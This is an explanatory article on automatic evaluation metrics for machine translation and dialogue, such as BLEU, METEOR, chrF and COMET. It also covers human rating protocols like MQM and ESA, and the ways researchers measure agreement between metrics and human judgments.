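# Learned metrics for machine translation and dialogue, and why human evaluation is still required

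## Scoring text by word overlap, and why it was not enough

A machine translation system translates text from one language into another, and a dialogue system writes replies to a person. Developers of both need to check repeatedly whether a change has improved the output. An evaluation metric is a formula or program that scores output without a human reader. In a learned metric, a trained model does at least part of the scoring. Researchers judge such a metric by how well its scores agree with people's ratings of the same output.

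Scoring by word overlap is difficult because language tasks rarely have one right answer. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the right answers. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, averaging about 24 words, and built up the possible English versions of each one phrase by phrase. When the work of all annotators was merged, the median sentence had about 210 billion English translations for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese. These collections were still incomplete, since an independent human translation differed from the nearest entry by 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

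Bilingual readers can handle this variety, but they are slow and must be paid. A developer who tries a new setting every day cannot hire a panel of them each time, so a formula is used instead, and it is often the only evaluation a published system receives. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper about a tool for human evaluation, reviews 108 translation papers from three large 2025 conferences. Of these, 26 used human evaluation, 27 did not need it, and 55 needed it but left it out.

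Most of the older formulas need a reference, a human-written translation or reply to compare with the system's output. At the segment level, a metric scores single outputs, usually a sentence or a paragraph each. At the system level, it ranks whole systems by their scores over a test set. A metric can be useful at the system level and close to useless at the segment level, and much of the early argument about BLEU concerns this difference.

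### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002. Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010 researchers expected every machine translation paper to use it.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens; a token is a word or a punctuation mark. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The counts are "clipped": an n-gram earns no more matches than the number of times it occurs in a reference, so an output that repeats "Italian" five times gets credit for one. The matches and the totals run over the entire test set before the division:

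$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{clipped n-gram matches}}{\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{n-grams in the output}}$$

The metric then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Single-word matches show roughly whether the vocabulary is right, and matches on longer runs of words give an indirect measure of word order and grammar.

Precision alone would favour outputs that are too short. Against the reference "We don't speak Italian.", the bare fragment "speak Italian" has perfect precision for single words and for pairs. A brevity penalty *BP* deals with this. If *c* is the total length of the output and *r* that of the references, then

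$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

For the fragment, *c* is 2 and *r* is 5 (the full stop counts), so the penalty is $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. The final score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

The BLEU formula leaves some choices open, and they affect the score more than one would expect. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Changing how the reference was split into tokens moved a single system's score by as much as 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers reported. Post's program sacreBLEU addressed this by fixing these choices and printing them next to the score.

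### A wrong translation that wins

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the metrics task at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano." The faulty translation, "I don't speak Spanish!", has the wrong person, the wrong language and an added exclamation mark. The paper's corrected version, "We don't speak Italian.", can serve as the reference. We can compare the faulty translation, candidate A, with a candidate B that is a little roundabout but correct: "Italian is not a language we speak."

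With all text in lower case and "don't" treated as one token, Candidate A has five tokens. Two of them, "don't" and "speak", match the reference, so its unigram precision is 2/5. One of its four bigrams, "don't speak", also matches, so its bigram precision is 1/4. The candidate is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. Its BLEU score up to bigrams is therefore $\sqrt{2/5 \times 1/4}$, or about 0.32.

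Candidate B has eight tokens, and four of them match the reference: "italian", "we", "speak" and the full stop. That is 4/8, a higher fraction than A's. But none of B's seven bigrams occurs in the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. B therefore scores 0, while A, the wrong translation, scores 0.32.

BLEU normally uses n-grams up to length four. With that setting, A also scores zero, because it shares no three-token sequence with the reference. A common fix adds one to both the number of matches and the total for every *n* above 1. Candidate A then scores 0.34 and B scores 0.20, so A still wrongly ranks above B.

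### The objection of 2006, and the reply

One badly ranked sentence proves little about a metric that sums over thousands. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued more broadly that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

BLEU counts matching n-grams without regard to where they appear in the output. One can therefore cut a sentence wherever two neighbouring tokens do not form a matching bigram and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A sentence of *k* tokens with *b* matching bigrams has $(k-b)!$ such orderings. Callison-Burch and his co-authors took an 18-token output about a prisoner led to a plane, with ten matching bigrams, and so had $8! = 40{,}320$ versions that score at least as well as the original, nearly all of them gibberish. For some long sentences in a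 real evaluation, the number passed $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing can also be replaced with any others without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and his co-authors conceded that the variants were artificial and that their number shrinks as translations get closer to the references. Still, a system's output could become harder to read without its BLEU score falling.

Two cases from practice supported the claim that a translation can be better without a higher BLEU score. One came from the 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, where human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first out of seven and BLEU ranked it sixth. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) with that entry included, and 87% without it. The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among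 machine-made phrase translations and editing the result. It may not have belonged in the contest, but its English was better, and its BLEU score did not reflect that. The other six entries all came from statistical systems of one type with the same training data, and most of those systems had used BLEU to set their internal weights.

The second case, which involved no human editing, compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system. The statistical system was deliberately weakened by training it on one sixty-fourth of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

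The usual defence of BLEU is that it was designed for averages over a whole test set, not for judging single sentences. There is good evidence for this. Dreyer and Marcu correlated BLEU with the amount of editing that human correctors needed to put a translation right. For translations from Arabic, scored against one reference, the correlation was 0.51 on single sentences, 0.71 on documents of four sentences and 0.96 on documents of 64 sentences. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, a 2018 survey of 284 published correlations from 34 papers, reached a similar conclusion. It found that BLEU is good enough to help developers of translation systems weed out bad ideas, but that the evidence does not support using it on single texts or for language generation outside translation.

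But averaging removes only random errors, not those that consistently favor the same system, and the Systran comparison was already an average, with BLEU computed over 2,000 sentences. Reiter's survey also shows that BLEU's agreement with human judgments varied widely from year to year. For German-to-English news translation at WMT, its correlation with human rankings was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German, it was −0.43 in 2009, which means that the systems people preferred tended to score lower. Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing systems built on different principles, which is what a reader of a benchmark usually wants to do.

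### Repairs: METEOR and chrF

If the trouble is that BLEU accepts only identical words, a natural step is to loosen the matching. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, paired each word of the output with at most one word of the reference. The program looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then for synonyms listed in the dictionary database WordNet. From the number of pairs *m* it computes precision *P*, the share of the output's words that have a partner, and recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that do. BLEU has no recall, only the brevity penalty. Word order enters through the number of "chunks" *ch*, unbroken stretches of paired words in the same order on both sides:

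$$\text{METEOR} = \Big(1 - \gamma\,(ch/m)^{\beta}\Big)\cdot\frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

METEOR's system-level correlation with human judgment was 0.964 on seven Chinese–English systems, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Most of the gain came from measuring recall, or how much of the reference the output covers, which alone reached 0.941. On single sentences, METEOR's correlation was still low, about 0.33 for Chinese and 0.35 for Arabic.

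The three constants began as guesses from early experiments. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, instead fitted them to human ratings, using a search that kept whichever values raised the correlation. When they fitted the English constants to the sum of the adequacy and fluency ratings, the largest possible penalty for broken word order fell from 50% to 28% of the score, but the penalty for milder disorder rose. Candidate A, whose two matching words form a single chunk, loses about 16% with the new constants, compared with about 6% with the old. The correlation on new data rose only modestly, from 0.570 to 0.578, but human ratings now served as training data for a metric, although they set only three numbers in a formula whose matching rules stayed fixed.

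Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, compares runs of one to six characters instead of whole words. It ignores spaces and combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall. Two inflected forms of one word share most of their characters, so chrF needs no stemmer or dictionary and suits languages with many word endings. It was still among the best segment-level metrics at WMT in 2025.

Neither repair handles the Italian sentence correctly for the right reason. The table gives the scores of A and B, and of a second pair in which the wrong translation is closer to the reference. The METEOR scores use the 2007 constants.

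| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU, up to bigrams | chrF | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't speak Spanish! | no | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Italian is not a language we speak. | yes | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| We don't speak Spanish. | no | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| We do not speak Italian. | yes | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

BLEU gets both pairs wrong. chrF gets the first pair wrong and the second right, because "don't" and "do not" share most of their letters. METEOR does the reverse. With its 2005 constants, it would have scored the first pair as a virtual tie, 0.375 to 0.377, so fitting the constants to human ratings did help. All three metrics score "We don't speak Spanish." above "Italian is not a language we speak." Each counts "Spanish" as unmatched text and penalizes it no more than a harmless change of phrasing.

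Dialogue makes this harder still, because a good reply may share no word at all with the reference reply.

### What a learned metric is meant to add

Dreyer and Marcu held that the formulas were sound but the references were too few. If BLEU or METEOR had every correct translation of a sentence, the distance from a system's output to the nearest one would be a fair score. Hardly anyone could collect references that way, because each sentence took an annotator two hours or more. A learned metric pursues the same goal with less annotation. A model that has processed a great deal of text can represent "Italian is not a language we speak" and "We don't speak Italian" as similar although they share no bigram, so it can match many correct translations to a single reference.

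Similarity in meaning does not determine how serious an error is. If a translation names the wrong language, the sentence keeps its topic and grammar but has the opposite practical use. People decide how heavily to penalize that error compared with clumsy word order, and a metric can learn this from their ratings. A supervised metric is a learned metric whose training data includes such ratings. An unsupervised metric relies on a model trained for other purposes, without human quality ratings.

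A reference-free metric, which may be supervised or unsupervised, scores a text using only the input and the output. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, or QE. It is cheaper because it can score text that nobody has translated by hand. Reiter gives a newer reason to use it: some systems now write as well as people or better, and when the output is expected to be better than the reference, a metric should not measure how similar the two are. Without a reference, a metric would have to find the fault in "I don't speak Spanish!" by comparing it directly with "Non parliamo italiano.", as a bilingual reader does.

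## Human ratings as the standard, and how far they can be trusted

Bilingual readers will agree that "I don't speak Spanish!" is a bad translation of "Non parliamo italiano," but they may disagree about how bad it is. Researchers can compare a metric only with ratings that particular people gave under particular instructions, not with quality itself. At the segment level, the metric has to predict the rating of a single output, averaged over the raters if there were several. At the system level, it has to predict each system's average rating over a whole test set, or at least how the systems rank by that average.

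WMT treats human ratings as final. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers ranked that year's entries with automatic metrics and said that a later human ranking would be more reliable and would replace theirs. But human ratings depend on who the raters are and what instructions they receive, and WMT has changed both several times.

### Grades, rankings and direct assessment

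At its first evaluation campaign, in 2006, WMT asked raters for two grades from 1 to 5, one for adequacy and one for fluency, which is how well the output reads in its own language. Candidate A, a translation of the Spanish sentence, is in perfect English and might get 5 for fluency but 2 for adequacy. The researchers who had entered the contest did the rating. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, trace the two grades to a 1966 report that graded translations for "intelligibility" and "fidelity".

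On a five-point scale, one rater's 3 can be another's 4. WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016, relative ranking, avoided this problem by asking raters only to put competing translations in order. A rater can see that "Italian is not a language we speak." is better than candidate A without deciding what a 3 means. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is than another, so candidate A comes last whether it is slightly worse than the others or complete nonsense. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, add that a system may look weak because raters happened to compare it only with the best ones. Correcting for this requires a statistical model, whose estimated scores are harder to interpret than plain averages.

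In 2017 WMT returned to grading, now with a single number from 0 to 100. This is direct assessment, or DA. Two findings lay behind the change: raters had been more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one, and fluency grades had turned out to follow adequacy grades closely, so one scale that stressed adequacy seemed enough. To allow for strict and lenient raters, WMT also standardises each score *x* with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores that the same rater gave:

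$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}_{\text{rater}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{rater}}}$$

Suppose two raters both give candidate A 25 points. For a lenient rater with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20, that is a *z*-score of −2.5, which indicates an extremely bad translation. For a strict rater with a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation, it is −1, which indicates an ordinary bad translation. We can't tell from either score what was wrong with the sentence.

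### MQM: a score computed from errors

Multidimensional quality metrics, or MQM, came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag and his colleagues at Google adapted it for research on machine translation. Their annotators do not give a score at all. They highlight each error in the text, up to five per segment, and assign it a category (mistranslation, omission, grammar, awkward style and so on) and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning. A minor error is noticeable but does no such harm. A fixed table then turns the errors into penalty points:

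| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Whole segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |

The points add up to a segment score between 0 (no errors) and 25, though WMT usually reports scores as negative numbers. In candidate A, "Spanish" for "Italian" is a major mistranslation, "I" for "we" is arguably another, and the exclamation mark is a minor punctuation error, so the total is 10.1. An annotator who considers the wrong pronoun minor would give 6.1. The score still depends on the annotator's judgment, but the annotations record that judgment, so a second person can dispute it error by error.

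The weights may not reflect how serious readers find each error. "We don't speak Spanish." gets a 5-point penalty, the same as a faithful translation with five awkward phrases, though few travellers would think those equally bad. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues did not ask readers how much worse a major error is than a minor one. They tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable when they resampled the data and telling systems apart.

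MQM is also expensive, at about one US dollar per segment for three trained annotators, according to its guidelines. Freitag and colleagues found by simulation that each system needs 951 ratings for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English before the ranking comes close to the one from their full data.

### ESA, and several translations at once

Error span annotation (ESA) is a compromise in which annotators mark minor and major errors, as in MQM, but do not categorize them, and then score the translation themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider is labeled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100. Lavie and colleagues used candidate A to illustrate the task and gave it 25%, a little below "flawed". Marking errors first is partly meant to make annotators look closely before they choose a score. At WMT in 2025, researchers tested metrics against ESA ratings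 for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM ratings for the other two.

The ESA pairs had two sets of human ratings, so Lavie and colleagues could check how often annotators agree about a complete failure. They took the translations that one annotator had scored below 10 and tested whether a second annotator's scores picked out the same ones. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, the result was 86% for English–Serbian and 13% for English–Russian. Some systems had written Serbian in the wrong alphabet, which is an obvious error. Where the failures were less obvious, the annotators mostly disagreed about which translations had failed completely.

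Contrastive ESA is meant to reduce this kind of disagreement by showing several translations of the same document side by side. An error in one translation then draws attention to the same error in another, and the annotator reads the source only once. The slider moves in steps of 5, and each of five bands has a fuller description. These descriptions give conflicting guidance on candidate A. Its "violation of meaning" puts it at 20 or below, but that band also describes a text that needs complete retranslation, and candidate A needs only two words changed and a full stop added.

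Zouhar and colleagues tested the method with professional translators from English into Japanese. In a small trial, they still showed one translation per screen and changed only the guidelines, the tutorial and the scale. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, although the work took a little longer. In the main trial, annotators rated ten translations of each of 97 segments, including one by a human translator. With three translations per screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the gap between annotators fell from 20 points to 17.

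Some of that speed may come from less thorough reading, since annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on screen and 1.9 with one. A translation also scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, by about half a point on average. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw each translation alone and third when they saw three together. Only one point separated third place from fifth when translations were seen alone, so the change in rank may be entirely due to chance, but it shows that a small shift in scores can reorder good systems.

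For 2026, WMT adopted contrastive ESA with three outputs on screen and the whole document in view (WMT, 2026). This changed the ratings that metrics are built to predict. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a metric they entered that year, which needed a cut-off score to separate translations with errors from those without. All their ESA data came from the older protocol, so they gave up looking for the best cut-off on those ratings and chose a setup whose results changed little when the cut-off moved.

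### Rating a conversation

Raters can check a translation against its source, but a reply in a conversation has no such fixed text, and researchers first have to decide how much of the conversation a rating should cover. For a turn rating, the rater reads the conversation up to one reply and grades only that reply, for instance from 1 to 5 for relevance. For a whole-conversation rating, the rater gives one grade at the end. This grade can differ from the average of the turn ratings. A chatbot that answers every message with a friendly question may earn good grades on each turn and still be tiring to talk to, and one insult can ruin a conversation even if the other nine replies are good.

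In pairwise comparison, raters choose between systems instead of grading them. In ACUTE-Eval, which Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller introduced in 2019, a rater reads two complete conversations side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each, and answers a question such as which of the two speakers they would rather talk to for a long time. A system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. As with relative ranking in translation, people find choosing easier than grading, but a system that wins 60% of its comparisons may have beaten a poor opponent.

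It also matters whether the raters took part in the conversation. ACUTE-Eval uses onlookers, who read other people's conversations. Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zouhar and colleagues mention as an example of comparison outside translation, uses participants, who put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for one. Participants know what they wanted and whether they got it, but each conversation has only one participant, so nobody can repeat the rating to check it. Several onlookers can rate the same transcript, so their agreement can be measured, but they have to guess what the participant wanted. A metric that uses only the transcript may similarly lack information that affects a participant's rating.

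### Professionals and crowdworkers disagree

WMT's DA ratings came partly from crowdworkers, people hired online for small paid tasks. Freitag and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having professional translators rate the WMT 2020 entries again. They used ten German translations of each of 1,418 English segments, and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese segments. Human translators wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones. For each language pair, six professionals used MQM, and six others used a plain scale from 0 to 6. Every segment got three ratings from each group, and all the professionals could see the full document. Crowdworkers also rated each segment once on the same scale.

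The table shows where some of the translations ranked under each method. WMT itself had rated only nine of the ten translations from Chinese.

| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (a free paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | |
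| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi_NLP (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both groups of professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation. The gap was wide under MQM, where the three human versions in German averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 penalty points per segment and the best machine version averaged 2.02. WMT's raters, by contrast, had put one human translation last in each language pair. In German this was the paraphrase, whose writers had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

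The WMT ratings differ from MQM in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of expertise. For Chinese–English, WMT's crowdworkers compared the output with a reference and never used the source. For English–German, the raters were researchers and translators who saw the source. Comparing the crowdworkers and professionals who both used the 0–6 scale is cleaner. For Chinese–English, the crowdworkers scored all ten translations between 4.83 and 5.11 and ranked THUNLP first, while the professionals ranked it seventh. Some of this difference may be noise, since the crowdworkers gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, but much of the noise should average out over 2,000 segments per system.

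Freitag and colleagues then correlated how the automatic metrics from WMT 2020 ranked the machine systems with each set of human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For English–German, the average correlation was 0.44 with WMT's ratings and 0.64 with MQM. For Chinese–English, it was 0.31 with WMT's ratings and 0.44 with MQM. Almost every metric agreed with the professionals more closely than the WMT raters agreed with them, and metrics built on pre-trained language models did somewhat better than the rest. The organisers of earlier contests may therefore have marked good metrics down for disagreeing with poor ratings.

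This result is limited, partly because there were only seven German machine systems to rank, so luck could account for much of any one correlation. Also, when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the outputs, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. The metrics could rank the machine systems reasonably well but did not give the human translations the higher scores they deserved.

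The professionals also differed from one another. In the Chinese–English data, the strictest of the six MQM annotators deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, although each rated about the same amount of output from every system. On single segments, the MQM scores correlated only at about 0.5 with those of the professionals who used the 0–6 scale. But the two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, ranked the systems in nearly the same order, which supports treating MQM as the better standard.

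### Reliable is not the same as valid

Ratings are reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, gives similar scores. They are valid if they measure what the evaluation is meant to find out. Most checks that translation researchers run on their protocols test reliability. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of a major error partly by how stable the resulting ranking was. Zouhar and colleagues judged contrastive ESA by its speed, by how well annotators agreed with one another and with themselves, and by whether part of the data gives the same ranking as the whole. A protocol could do well on all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing.

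Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a case where this seems to have happened, though in summarisation rather than translation or dialogue. SummEval is a public dataset of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to assess outputs) rate the same summaries, then compared its scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

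| Correlation, lowest and highest of the four qualities | |
|---|---|
| LLM judge with the three experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| LLM judge with the five crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts' average with crowdworkers' average | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The same judge's scores would count as decent agreement with people if the panel were experts, and as no agreement if it were the crowd. A better judge would not have closed this gap. Narayanan used six models of one family as judges, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

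The tempting explanation is that the crowdworkers clicked at random, but random clicks would not agree with one another. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average over *k* raters from the reliability $R_1$ of a single one:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence, $R_1$ is 0.49 for crowdworkers and 0.56 for experts. The average of five crowdworkers therefore has a reliability of 0.83, and the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.79. On reliability alone, the crowd average is slightly preferable.

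Narayanan then measured what the ratings varied with. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were responding quite consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. That may be a real property of the texts, but it can't show which system summarises best, which is what the dataset is for.

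Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are bad raters, and these results do not show that they are. The crowdworkers were native speakers of English who had passed a screening and earned about 12 dollars an hour on average. The two panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first scores in the second round. This must have raised the experts' agreement, which went from 0.41 to 0.71 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect. We cannot tell from the data whether the panels diverged because of the people or the procedure. The data show only that the experts' ratings contain information about the systems and the crowd's do not, which does not prove the experts right.

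Few datasets would let anyone notice such a problem, because most publish one merged score per item or draw on a single group of raters. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate LLM judges, and only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two separate panels. WMT's data allow this comparison only for whole systems, because direct assessment (DA) collected just one or two ratings per segment.

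## Measuring whether a metric agrees with people

Even with sound ratings, researchers still have to reduce two lists of numbers, one from people and one from a metric, to a single figure for agreement. They call this step meta-evaluation. Several such figures exist, and one can make a metric look excellent while another makes the same metric look useless. An invented contest between four translation systems shows how:

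| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 0.80 |
| X | 85 | 0.83 |
| Y | 84 | 0.81 |
| Z | 60 | 0.40 |

### Four measures of agreement

Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. With human scores $h_i$, metric scores $m_i$ and their means $\bar h$ and $\bar m$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

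Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. It depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their direction.

Spearman correlation, *ρ*, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It measures how closely the metric's ordering of the systems matches the human ordering, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

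Kendall correlation, *τ*, and pairwise accuracy, *PA*, both compare systems two at a time. If the metric and the raters order *C* pairs the same way and *D* pairs the opposite way, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad PA = \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Pairwise accuracy (PA) is the fraction of system pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the system that people rated higher. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out that PA and Kendall's correlation ($\tau$) always rank metrics identically, since $\tau = 2\,PA - 1$. Guessing gives a PA of about 0.5 and a $\tau$ of about 0.

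| Measure | All four systems | Without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |

The metric gets two pairs wrong, W against X and W against Y. These errors barely lower the Pearson correlation because Z lies so far below the rest that it supplies three quarters of the sum in the numerator. Any metric that scores Z far below the others will get a high *r*. But a developer would be choosing among W, X and Y, and the metric ranks W last of the three when it is the best.

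### Outliers in the WMT results

WMT used Spearman correlation until 2013 and then moved to Pearson, partly because Spearman penalizes swapping two nearly equal systems as heavily as swapping two very different ones. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) used the 2019 contest to examine how reliable the Pearson figures were.

They first needed a way to identify outliers. The common method counts standard deviations from the mean, but an outlier shifts both. In the example, Z is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and would pass as normal. Mathur and colleagues used medians instead:

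$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \text{median}(h)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|h - \text{median}(h)|}$$

They dropped any system whose *z* was above 2.5 or below −2.5. System Z has a *z* of −5.5 and system W has 1.2, so only Z is dropped. The rule uses only the human scores. When people and the metric rate a system very differently, that is evidence against the metric, and dropping the system for that reason would hide the metric's error.

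The table gives Pearson correlations before and after the removal. ESIM is a supervised metric and YiSi-2 a reference-free one.

| Language pair | Systems removed | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 1 of 11 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
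| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English–German, BLEU correlated with human scores almost as well as ESIM until the two outlier systems were removed. Without them, BLEU fell behind, and YiSi-2 had no correlation with the human scores. For Gujarati–English, removing one bad system made most metrics look better than they were, because they had scored that system too high. Reporting the correlation both with and without outliers is safer.

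The paper also found that four systems of similar quality are too few to give a reliable correlation. In 2019, WMT's organisers had noticed that for seven of 18 language pairs, correlations shrank as they narrowed the field to the best systems, sometimes falling below zero for the top four, which suggested that metrics fail on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues computed the correlation for every run of four neighbouring systems, from the worst to the best, and found it unstable at all levels of quality. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although those two groups share three systems.

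Mathur and colleagues compared metric scores with human judgments for 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU found no significant difference, people still preferred one system in half the pairs. When BLEU found a significant difference of up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half the pairs, and at 3 to 5 points they saw none in about a quarter. Published papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points. chrF, ESIM and YiSi-1 (which compares output and reference by meaning) made fewer errors than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics tested, so agreement between several metrics is weaker evidence than it seems. Mathur and colleagues advised researchers to stop using BLEU and TER (a count of the edits that turn the output into the reference), and not to draw conclusions from small metric differences without human evaluation.

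### Which metric picks the better system?

A typical WMT language pair has 10 to 15 systems. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used far more data, because Microsoft had routinely paid bilingual speakers to rate its own translation systems and those of competitors. Between 2018 and early 2021, these raters gave 2.3 million sentence ratings to 4,380 systems, covering 232 translation directions. Each comparison tested two to four systems on the same set of about 500 sentences.

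Kocmi and colleagues compared 3,344 pairs of systems. They chose pairwise accuracy because people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, and because some metrics' scales vary by language, which distorts a correlation over pooled score differences. The last column of the table covers only the 1,717 pairs whose human ratings differed significantly (p < 0.05).

| Metric | Type | All pairs, % | Clear pairs, % |
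|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | supervised | 83.4 | 96.5 |
| COMET-src | supervised, reference-free | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Prism | unsupervised | 80.6 | 94.5 |
| BLEURT | supervised | 80.0 | 93.8 |
| ESIM | supervised | 78.7 | 92.9 |
| BERTScore | unsupervised | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| chrF | string matching | 75.6 | 89.5 |
| TER | string matching | 75.6 | 89.2 |
| CharacTER | string matching | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| BLEU | string matching | 74.6 | 88.2 |
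| Prism-src | unsupervised, reference-free | 73.4 | 85.3 |
| EED | string matching | 68.8 | 79.4 |

On the clear pairs, BLEU ranked the wrong system higher more than three times as often as COMET did. In those 203 wrong decisions, BLEU scored the worse system higher by a median of 1.3 points, a margin many researchers would have trusted. COMET-src was nearly as accurate as COMET without using a reference, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues.

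The data gave little support for the idea that COMET led because it had trained on WMT's ratings of news translations. Kocmi and colleagues had removed the WMT test sets, and COMET reached 97.3% on news in target languages that WMT's raters had never covered. On 78 pairs that translated parliamentary debates, COMET reached 93.6% and chrF 57.7%.

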